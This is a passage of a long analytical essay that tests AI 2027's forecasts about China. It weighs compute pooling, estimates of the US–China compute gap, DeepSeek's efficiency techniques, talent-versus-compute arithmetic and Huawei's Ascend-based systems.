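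AI 2027 describes its assumptions as conservative, meaning generous to China. It assumes that American enforcement stays poor, that China centralises almost all its compute while America barely centralises at all, and that the process is nearly complete by 2027. It says that relaxing any of these assumptions would widen the American lead. However, crediting the leading American company with every chip it has favours the United States. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute but split it between frontier research, cloud customers and other internal uses. Their frontier laboratories may not get even half. If a company with 15–20% of the world's compute gave half to its laboratory, the laboratory would have 7.5–10%, no more than the pooled Chinese project. Successful pooling could therefore have eliminated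 the American lead in project compute.

### The gap if China does not pool

Without the merger, the compute gap would be much wider. *Why America Wins* puts DeepSeek's share of world compute at barely 1%, compared with the 15–20% it forecasts for the leading American company.

| Case | American share of world AI compute | Chinese share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole countries, 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
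| Leading projects, China pools as in *Why America Wins* | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5–2 to 1 |
| Leading projects, AI 2027's collective in mid-2026 | 15–20% | about 6% | 2.5–3.3 to 1 |
| Leading projects, DeepSeek on its own | 15–20% | about 1% | 15–20 to 1 |

If critics are right that Beijing isn't racing to AGI, the scenario loses the pooling of chips that keeps China close. On AI 2027's own figures, these critics must then accept a larger American lead than the scenario forecasts. This conflicts with the view, which Graylin holds, that the two countries are nearly level. Graylin avoids the conflict by denying that compute decides who leads, but the argument about Beijing's aims then depends on a separate argument that Chinese engineers can make up for missing chips.

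A ratio of 15 to 1 probably overstates the gap between the leading laboratories. DeepSeek became famous for achieving a lot with little compute, and Alibaba and ByteDance, which run large computing businesses, have more chips than DeepSeek. If the best-supplied Chinese laboratory had 3% of world compute, the gap would be between 5 to 1 and 7 to 1.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable AI, since research does not divide neatly among more machines. This implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If that rule held for the gaps above, a pooled Chinese project would work at 70–80% of the American pace, while a laboratory facing a 15-to-1 disadvantage would work at about a quarter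 of it. One example is weak support for a general rule, but it gives a sense of how much the forecast depends on pooling.

The size of the lead also matters to AI 2027's plot. The American company's decision whether to slow down is so hard because China is only a few months behind. With a larger lead, the company would have more time to deal with warning signs. The specialists' objection therefore weakens the scenario's sense of emergency more than its assumption of an American chip advantage.

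### Signs of an awakening

The forecast was specific enough to check, although some of the signs proposed for checking it were weak. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) examined nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the first days after AI 2027 was published. The paper suggested censorship as a possible sign of how seriously Beijing took AGI. It predicted more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter control of domestic discussion and an official line on China's AI ambitions if the leadership came to see AGI as a national security priority.

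In April 2025 readers in China could open the AI 2027 website without special software. An article on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, reproduced the timeline but left out everything about China. A blogger on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026 and joked that it had happened ahead of schedule. This evidence doesn't clearly show whether the scenario was censored. Most of the posts had few readers, and writers may have cut sensitive passages themselves, so even a change in what the posts included would have been hard to interpret.

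By December 2026 there was no public sign that China had merged its AI companies into a national laboratory. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own name in July, while the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai as separate firms. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Alibaba pursuing its own investment plan.

Beijing might be able to hide a modest AI project, but it could hardly hide one as large as AI 2027 forecasts. That project would take almost half of China's AI compute and most of its new chips, and the loss would quickly affect other Chinese companies. In 2026, those companies were still training very large models and competing for customers.

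### Connecting chips without pooling them

The Chinese government was working on a similar-sounding problem: how to connect public computing resources that belong to different owners and use different kinds of chip. Its plan, *算力互联互通行动计划* ("Action Plan for the Interconnection of Computing Power"), calls for common standards and identifiers by 2026, along with platforms that link the public resources of the leading computing companies. The connections should cover most of the country by 2028. The plan describes the approach as market-led, with the government promoting it.

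The result would be something like an electricity grid. A factory or start-up could rent spare capacity in another province. The owners would keep their chips, and no single laboratory would have priority access to them.

Distance between data centres also makes pooled chips less useful for training. In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of the calculation, exchange results, and repeat the process. Fast links inside a data centre keep the waiting short, but exchanges between distant cities take longer and can leave chips idle much of the time. Engineers can reduce the problem by exchanging results less often, but a national network of rented chips is still a poor substitute for one big cluster.

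In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its five-year plan for the communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*. The plan sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of "intelligent" computing capacity by 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry wants a three-level network, 枢纽-区域-边缘 ("hub–region–edge"), that runs from major computing centres to small installations near users. It also wants cheap compute for small firms and a single national market in computing services.

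One part of the plan does point towards concentration. It calls for the orderly deployment of clusters of 10,000 chips and of 100,000 or more, and for better long-distance transmission between the hubs. The largest clusters would have as many chips as xAI's Memphis cluster had, though each Chinese-made chip would be less powerful. The clusters and the better transmission would make pooling easier if Beijing chose it. But the ministry does not assign the clusters to any particular laboratory, and the American industry also builds several large clusters for competing companies.

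The site that most resembles AI 2027's zone is probably in Wuhu, a city in Anhui province and one of the places called the "Stargate of China". DC Journal's opinion piece *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* puts the planned investment in Wuhu's 760-acre "data island" at $37 billion. A site that large shows that China can concentrate data centres, but not that it has merged its research efforts, since many companies can work separately on the same island.

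### Reading the 9,800-exaflop target

The ministry's target was, if anything, cautious. It requires growth of only about 44% a year, and China was already ahead of that pace. A vice minister put capacity at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). By September, the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) put it at 2,185 exaflops, 37% above the 2025 figure after at most nine months.

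The 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in that report's title is even easier to misread, because it is a five-year total that includes mobile networks and broadband. The total for the previous five years was 3.7 trillion, according to the indicators in the ministry's plan, so total spending on information infrastructure will barely rise even as computing capacity grows sixfold.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts an H100 as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. By that measure, the official total of 1,590 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The ministry doesn't state the numerical precision behind its figures. If it counts 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed, the total doubles to 1.6 million.

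For comparison, Epoch AI thinks that at the end of 2025 Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI significantly more, while the two of them and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. All the capacity in China's official count, if pooled, might have equalled that of one leading American laboratory. The 2030 target works out at 5–10 million H100-equivalents, so a training run that needed millions of GPUs would take a large part of the country's total. These comparisons are rough, because the official count might omit chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and capacity figures don't measure how well or how often anyone uses the chips. Still, they support AI 2027's view that China needed to pool its chips to come near the American leaders in compute.

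They also suggest why Beijing might not want to pool its chips. A leadership that wants AI mainly as an economic tool would keep chips scattered partly on purpose, because a chip that is training a model for the national project can't run a hospital's chatbot or inspect a factory's parts at the same time. If the state gave two thirds of its chips to one laboratory, the AI+ Initiative would have only the remaining third.

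Parrack describes the same trade-off from the American side. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have roughly 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI in the economy and the military. This figure takes Chinese compute as 1 and American compute as 9, which leaves 0.5 and 8.5. It also assumes that American laboratories match China's research compute jointly. If five laboratories each matched it, the ratio would fall to 13. National totals therefore matter for deployment, regardless of CSIS's argument about training.

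### The gap in 2026

AI 2027 forecast that the national compute gap would stay around 5 to 1. Later estimates are all higher. In November 2025 Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that America had ten times China's compute, measured in total operations, and that the advantage was growing. Parrack put the gap at about 9 to 1 in October 2026. The following month Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology and industry, put it at roughly 7 to 1 in *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency.

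The American share may have changed little. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, counting chips by where they are deployed. If that is right, and the United States has 7 to 10 times as much compute as China, then China has 7.5–11% of the world total. That is below the 15% in *Why America Wins* and a little below the 12% in AI 2027.

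AI 2027's own inputs imply that the compute gap would widen. It reported that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for them. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys less than a sixth as much compute, a gap of 6.4 to 1 in new purchases. AI 2027 concluded that the overall gap would stay the same size, but adding compute at 6.4 to 1 to a stock that starts at 5 to 1 would widen it.

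None of these estimates is a simple count of chips owned. OpenAI rents capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so a count by owner would attribute most of its compute to other companies. A count by location has a different problem, because American companies also operate data centres abroad. ByteDance, for example, rents chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia. The compute gap is wider if those chips are counted as American because Oracle owns them than if they are counted as Chinese because ByteDance uses them.

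Parrack gives a leading American laboratory about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, far less than the 9-to-1 national gap. If both figures measure the same thing, the Chinese laboratory's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times the American laboratory's share of America's. The Chinese industry would then be much more concentrated than the American one without any order from Beijing. Compute rented abroad may account for some of the difference.

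Either way, the 3.5 to 1 gap is roughly double what AI 2027 forecast with pooling, but far below the 15 to 1 that DeepSeek's share implied without it. The lack of a national project left China further behind in compute than the scenario predicted, but large Chinese companies had already concentrated some of the country's chips.

The forecast of the model gap was more accurate than the assumptions behind it. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, at or just beyond the top of the three-to-six-month range in *Why America Wins*. China did not pool its chips and had a smaller share of them than forecast, yet its models fell only slightly further behind than expected, so something besides pooled compute was keeping them close.

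### What the authors have said since

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the forecast pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The grading stops at the end of 2025, so it does not assess the China chapter, but some of its findings bear on the American side of the compute comparison. Compute had grown mostly as predicted, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The race between American companies was closer than expected, with a lead of at most two months instead of the three to nine months the scenario had given OpenBrain.

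A defender of the forecast could apply the same 65% pace to Beijing. The 15 or so months between AI 2027's publication and mid-2026 would then become 23, moving the forecast to around March 2027. This adjustment is generous, because a leader's decision to nationalise an industry does not follow benchmark scores. And when Claude Mythos did provide a suitable shock in 2026, Beijing responded by guarding its technology.

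The grading also pushed back the later stages of the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, which gives Beijing more time to change its mind about pooling its chips.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* in August 2026 that the team had tried to give its most likely view on broad matters such as government involvement, then filled in details it knew were individually improbable. This is a reasonable standard for judging the China chapter. The lack of a zone at the Tianwan plant hardly matters, because that was a detail. But a state takeover of AI research and the pooling of half the country's compute are broad matters, and their absence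 counts against the forecast.

Lifland also said the team could have adjusted its compute figures a little without changing the story very much. That holds for the choice between 12% and 15% of world compute, but not for pooling, which changes the gap between the leading projects by a factor of up to ten.

He also recalled that the team had tried to write an ending in which humanity slowed down for much longer than a few months, but struggled to make the geopolitics believable. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the policy proposal that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, addresses that problem. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but American and Chinese action delays it until 2040.

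Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gave a personal account of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation in the late 2020s, after several alarms like the one over Mythos, and Beijing agrees. The scenario allows America to be unusually wise but requires its rivals to behave believably, so it gives China reasons to accept. China shares the United States' worries about the speed of change, social disruption and the risk of extinction. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

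Under the recommended deal, the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all continue training models there, under a cap on capabilities that rises for all of them at the same time. Axios' *First look* (2026) similarly describes a "verified slowdown" with several companies in several countries. This arrangement does not depend on DeepCent having absorbed its rivals. But the authors have not withdrawn the earlier forecast, and their recommendation does not show what they now expect Beijing to do if nobody offers it a deal.

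Beijing is more cautious in AI 2040 than in AI 2027, where it steals OpenBrain's model, and is therefore closer to the specialists' picture. But it still has to care about the race. An enforced tie in superintelligence is worth a great deal to a government that thinks superintelligence will decide the balance of power, while one that wants cheap, adequate AI in every factory may see less reason to let American inspectors into nearly all its data centres.

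The inspection plan also depends on where China puts its chips. By the plan's estimates, investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and sales records lead to many of the others, and a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the hidden 1.5%. But smuggled chips leave poorer records, and the industry ministry's hub–region–edge network would spread some of China's compute across many small installations, which would be harder to inspect than a single pooled project at Tianwan would have been.

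## DeepSeek and the claim that talent and efficiency make up for chips

China's models stayed within months of the American ones in 2026 even though China had not pooled its chips. Graylin and others explain this by arguing that good engineers can make up for missing hardware. Their best example is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI had announced o1, the model that made this method famous, only four months earlier. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that R1's results were comparable to o1's. They thought it doubly impressive that a company with fewer resources had caught up so fast.

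Graylin estimates that about half of the world's AI researchers grew up and studied in China, and that researchers working there publish more than 40% of AI papers. He also thinks the export controls spurred DeepSeek's efficiency breakthroughs, because its engineers had to work around a shortage of chips. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) that rich laboratories waste GPUs on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to fit their algorithms and computing systems closely together. If he is right, a country with more researchers and a stronger incentive to save compute might improve its methods faster than its rival adds chips.

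### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek has published its methods in unusual detail. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model on which R1 builds. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a conventional model uses all its parameters on every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network consists of small subnetworks, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (5.5%) on each token, which reduces the compute per token roughly in proportion.

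Such a router tends to favour a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Earlier designs penalised uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the system lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

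V3 also saves memory. To produce each new token, a model reads stored data about all the earlier ones, and in a long conversation this cache takes up much of a chip's memory. V3 compresses the data for each token into a shorter list of numbers. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93%. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, since one chip can serve more users.

The clearest case of scarcity producing efficiency is how DeepSeek managed communication between the chips that trained V3. These were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with the export rules. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This is a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts model like V3, because tokens constantly travel between chips that hold different experts. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that the chips kept calculating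 while the data moved, which hid almost all of the delay. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster than using the usual 16-bit numbers, though Patel and colleagues note that leading American laboratories had already been doing this for some time.

These savings were large but broadly in line with the general trend. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that V3's training took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of AI 2027's estimate for GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate that CNAS cites, it would have fallen about sixfold in that time. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek probably beat the trend, but the whole industry was making much of the same saving.

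### What the 2026 models added

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents a larger model, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. It can take in a million tokens at once, the length of several long novels. With that much text, comparing each new token with all the earlier ones takes more computation than anything else. V4 alternates between two ways of reducing this work. In some layers it merges the stored data of neighbouring tokens, at a ratio of four to one according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, and uses only the most relevant merged entries. In others it merges far more tokens together and uses all the merged entries.

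With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, required. Hugging Face puts the cache at about 2% of what a common conventional design would need. These reductions matter most for agents, which have to keep track of everything they have done during long tasks.

DeepSeek increased its training compute even as its methods became more efficient. It trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. V4-Pro's training compute, estimated roughly by multiplying tokens by active parameters, was about three times V3's. DeepSeek still judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be three to six months behind that of the best American models. Better methods make each additional chip more useful, so an efficient laboratory has as much reason to want more chips as a wasteful one.

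### The $6 million and the $1.6 billion

Much of the excitement about R1 came from a reported training cost of about $6 million, but that figure was for V3. DeepSeek trained V3 for 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs.

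DeepSeek's reported cost is credible for the final training run it covers. The standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Cheap final runs are not unique to China. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an American model with 32 billion parameters that took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at the same hourly price. That total also leaves out any substantial research that might have lengthened the project.

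In response to the early reports, AI Futures Project wrote that DeepSeek's "real cost" was probably closer to $1.6 billion. That figure matches Patel and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek's servers, which excludes another $944 million for operating them. Patel and colleagues believed the company had access to about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. DeepSeek shared these with its parent, High-Flyer, and the two used them for financial trading, research and serving users as well as for training. The cost estimate is also rough, and OODA Loop's summary of the same analysis gives $1.3 billion for the servers.

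The two figures are compatible because one covers the cost of DeepSeek's hardware and the other the cost of a single training run. V3's final run used about 4% of the estimated 50,000 GPUs for two months. It is fairer to compare that run with a single American one. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek's final run was several times cheaper. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares it with $50–100 million for GPT-4, which exaggerates the achievement because GPT-4 was nearly two years older.

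The larger figure weakens the idea that DeepSeek needed hardly any chips. DeepSeek's compressed memory cache alone took a team several months and many experiments to develop. AI Futures adds that the company had bought a large number of chips just before the controls began. That is partly right, since High-Flyer acquired 10,000 A100s in 2021. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the controls, so it also benefited from loose rules.

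AI Futures therefore expected such successes to become harder. An anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, interviewed in *Topology of "China AI"*, similarly recalls that people in China came to see DeepSeek as a unique case that others could not repeat. The following year's models are evidence against that view. DeepSeek reports that V4 is roughly level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on public tests of agents. At least three Chinese companies had learned to build models of about the same quality, so one hedge fund's early stockpile of GPUs can't be the whole explanation.

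### Leaks, and who has the better methods

AI Futures also responded to the argument that China might improve its algorithms fast enough to offset its shortage of chips, because it has four times America's population and graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The group doubted this partly because algorithms spread between companies, which query one another's models, read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. For example, Yao Shunyu, who leads AI research at Tencent, previously worked at OpenAI.

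Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, is an example of how methods spread. The American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Moonshot then used it to double what its models learned from each token, according to its founder, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4. Methods also move from China to the West. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy almost immediately any improvement DeepSeek published.

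If methods spread this quickly, neither Chinese nor American researchers can build a lasting lead on algorithms alone. AI Futures uses leaks to explain why the two countries' leading companies are within about a year of each other. The exchange is uneven because Chinese companies usually publish their models with detailed papers, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. A government could try to stop the leaks, but AI Futures thinks many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without their phones.

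AI Futures also thought that America probably had the better algorithms. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, released a month before R1, was cheaper to use and did better on the only three benchmarks Google reported. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was selling access to R1 at cost, while Google was probably making money at its lower price. They also noticed that DeepSeek's R1 paper omitted the tests on which the model did not lead.

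The same analysts credited DeepSeek with advances that leading laboratories had not yet made, and reported that many of those laboratories had taken an interest in its compressed cache. So in early 2025 the United States was probably ahead overall, but DeepSeek led in some of the techniques that make models cheap to run.

### What extra researchers are worth

AI Futures' most ambitious reply is that compute limits what talent can achieve. It estimates that a thousandfold increase in talent would make progress only 25 times faster, and concludes from this that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers".

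The figure of 25 comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which describes a hypothetical company whose researchers suddenly work 30 times as fast. Its chips do not speed up, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people with a tenth of their usual compute would work at 40% of their usual pace, and those with a thirtieth at 22%. Thirty times the speed at 22% efficiency gives about seven times the progress. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making them all as good as the company's best multiplies it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then reduce the total to 26 because near-identical AI researchers would share blind spots. A separate survey of laboratory staff led to a figure of 24.

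Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the evidence behind these steps is thin. They asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research depends more on compute. The multiplier for quality is based on answers from eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

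Even if 25 is right, it does not support the conclusion about China. The following calculation is an illustration, not AI Futures' own. It uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, which METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes as similar to what AI Futures assumes for labour and compute:

speed of research = talent^0.47 × compute^0.53

The talent exponent is 0.47 because 1,000 raised to that power is about 25. The compute exponent is 0.53 because the two exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same assumption about research effort.

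Kokotajlo and Lifland's separate steps imply lower exponents. If 30 times as many researchers triple the speed, the talent exponent is 0.32, and if cutting compute to a tenth leaves 40% of the speed, the compute exponent is 0.40. The lower talent exponent may fit China's case better, because its supposed advantage is more people, not people who think faster.

| Advantage | Speed gain with exponents 0.47 and 0.53 | Speed gain with exponents 0.32 and 0.40 |
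|---|---|---|
| China has 2 times the talent | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| China has 4 times the talent | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| United States has 5 times the compute | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| United States has 10 times the compute | 3.4 | 2.5 |

America's compute advantage outweighs China's talent advantage in every comparison, but talent clearly matters. With the higher exponents, if America had five times the compute and China had four times the talent, American research would be only about a quarter faster than China's. If America had ten times the compute and China had twice the talent, American research would be 2.5 times as fast. China would need about six times the talent to cancel a fivefold compute lead, and about 14 times to cancel a tenfold one. AI Futures made the talent advantage look negligible by comparing it with a thousandfold increase, but a fivefold compute advantage would also look small in that comparison.

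The calculation assumes that the exponents stay constant, although extra researchers might eventually run out of compute for their experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with a formula in which the speed of progress approaches a ceiling as labour increases. The ceiling is 32 times the original speed in its example settings. Doubling the researchers still gives 1.4 times the speed, and quadrupling them gives 1.9 times, the same as in the table. A compute bottleneck that is severe after a thousandfold increase in researchers may therefore hardly matter after a fourfold increase.

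The formula also assumes that neither country learns from the other. If American research were 1.5 times as fast and nothing leaked, Chinese laboratories would make eight months of progress in a year and fall another four months behind. The model gap has not grown nearly that fast, so AI Futures' argument about leaks explains more of what has happened than its argument about bottlenecks.

In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast, compute for experiments is still a bottleneck, but progress also depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the earlier survey, the eight researchers had estimated that a company staffed only with its best people would progress about six times as fast as one staffed only with its median people. If that is roughly right, where the best few hundred researchers work matters more than how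 many researchers a country has. The 2025 forecast also puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, which gives China more time to obtain chips.

### Where the researchers are

Graylin's figure of about half counts researchers by where they were born and educated, so it includes someone who studied at Tsinghua and now works at OpenAI. Even if every Chinese-educated researcher had stayed in China, the country would have four times as many researchers as the United States only if the United States had no more than an eighth of the world's total. AI Futures accepts a Chinese advantage of two to four times only for the sake of argument. It is not sure which country has more talent, because the United States recruits from around the world. It gives the example of Ilya Sutskever, a leading American AI researcher who was born in Russia, grew up in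 Israel and studied in Canada.

DeepSeek shows what a company can do with people educated in China. It recruited only there, often at leading universities, and cared more about ability and curiosity than credentials. Patel and colleagues put its staff at about 150 in early 2025 and reported that it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Its job advertisements also promised unrestricted use of tens of thousands of GPUs. Talent therefore depends partly on compute, because a laboratory with few chips will find it harder to hire the people who could make the best use of them.

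The engineer in *Topology of "China AI"* thinks China's real strength is its much larger workforce for installing fibre, building data centres and running networks. These workers help a country deploy AI quickly, but they don't add to the number of researchers looking for better algorithms. He thinks the core teams at DeepSeek and Qwen, with perhaps 100–200 people each, are about as large as their American counterparts, and that Chinese observers badly underestimate Silicon Valley's best people.

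Others in China are more confident. In Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, a translated discussion from Chinese state television, the company founder Wang Qian said that two or three years earlier people had questioned whether China had enough talent. Most now accept, he said, that it is level with the United States in talent and frontier research, though still behind in computing power and chips. State television encourages optimism, but even by this account Chinese talent only matches America's, so China would have no talent advantage to offset the compute gap.

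### What Chinese laboratory leaders say

At AGI-Next, a conference hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu in Beijing on 10 January 2026, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic. Some English-language reports, including one quoted by OODA Loop, gave his estimate as "less than 20 per cent", but the translations by ChinaTalk and in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) both give 20%.

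eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes the low estimate to researchers from several companies, but Yao, who was on the panel, thought the probability was quite high. He argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. To take the lead, he said, China would need better lithography machines, a stronger software ecosystem, business customers willing to pay, and more people prepared to take risks on unproven ideas.

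Lin's pessimism was mainly about compute. He said that America might have 10 to 100 times as much as China. Ten times is close to the highest estimates of the national gap, but 100 times is far above them. He may have meant compute for research, because he added that OpenAI and others put huge amounts of compute into the next generation of models, while his own team uses most of its compute to meet existing commitments. If America had five times China's compute and used half of it for research, while China used a fifth of its own, the gap in research compute would be 12.5 to 1.

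Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that China's success with open models might be misleading, because most American models are closed and the real gap might still be widening. These speakers had some reason to stress the shortage, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute for the Chinese industry. But Lin also said that speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything, so he was hardly telling his audience what it wanted to hear.

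Lin's description of his workload also suggests how efficiency might help China most. If a Chinese laboratory uses 80% of its chips to serve customers and 20% for research, a method that halves the chips needed to serve customers would let it move 40% of its chips to research, tripling its research compute. An American laboratory that starts with an even split could increase its research compute by only 50% with the same method. Efficiency gains like V4's could therefore narrow the gap in research compute even if American companies copied them immediately. The advantage would shrink if lower prices attracted many more users, as they often do.

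The government is also trying to get more from China's existing hardware. Kendra Schaefer wrote for DigiChina that the export controls had pushed the Five-Year Plan in this direction. The plan calls for a national computing network and closer control over local governments, many of which had built data centres without checking whether anyone needed them. Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up the development of advanced chips, which is now an engineering problem, but it can stop the chips China already has from standing idle.

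## Huawei's chips and the forecast that China could not make enough of its own

AI 2027 assumed that China could not make many more of its own chips in time. In its follow-up, AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese production would not grow "quickly enough to matter by 2027". It thought Huawei could already make chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but only with wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) from TSMC. It expected that as the controls tightened, Huawei would be left with the wafers it could smuggle, and it thought SMIC, the Chinese alternative to TSMC, was still far behind.

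On 10 April 2025, a week after AI 2027 appeared, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its Ascend chips. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter complained that AI 2027's compute forecast "basically completely ignores China" in its section on production. Someone who referred to the AI 2027 team as "we" replied that the forecast included Chinese production and still had China well behind in 2027. They added that CloudMatrix was about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much. If Chinese companies bought only CloudMatrix systems, these figures would mean that American companies were adding eight to ten times as much compute.

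### How Huawei makes up for weaker chips

A scale-up domain is a group of chips with especially fast links, which let them work almost as one machine. Nvidia's usual domain has 72 chips in one rack, while CloudMatrix has 384 in 16 racks connected by optical links.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) rate the Ascend 910C, the chip in CloudMatrix, at 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5. A CloudMatrix therefore has about 290 H100-equivalents, and an Nvidia rack of B200s has 180. The CloudMatrix has 1.6 times the compute but needs more than five times as many chips.

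AI Futures Project replied to the CloudMatrix objection by comparing manufacturing costs. To match Nvidia's compute and memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its memory), Huawei needed about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area, which might roughly double the manufacturing cost. Huawei used Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory, and AI Futures expected the disadvantage to grow if Huawei had to rely on Chinese suppliers.

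Huawei plans much larger domains, which it calls SuperPoDs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, compares them with Nvidia's systems:

| System | Chips in one domain | Link speed per chip (terabytes a second) | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | late 2027 |
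| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

The link speeds are not fully comparable. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all 72 are sending at once. Huawei can do the same with 384 chips but not with 8,192. It therefore arranges the SuperPoD in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system. Data going from one end to the other passes through shared links and may have to wait. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system.

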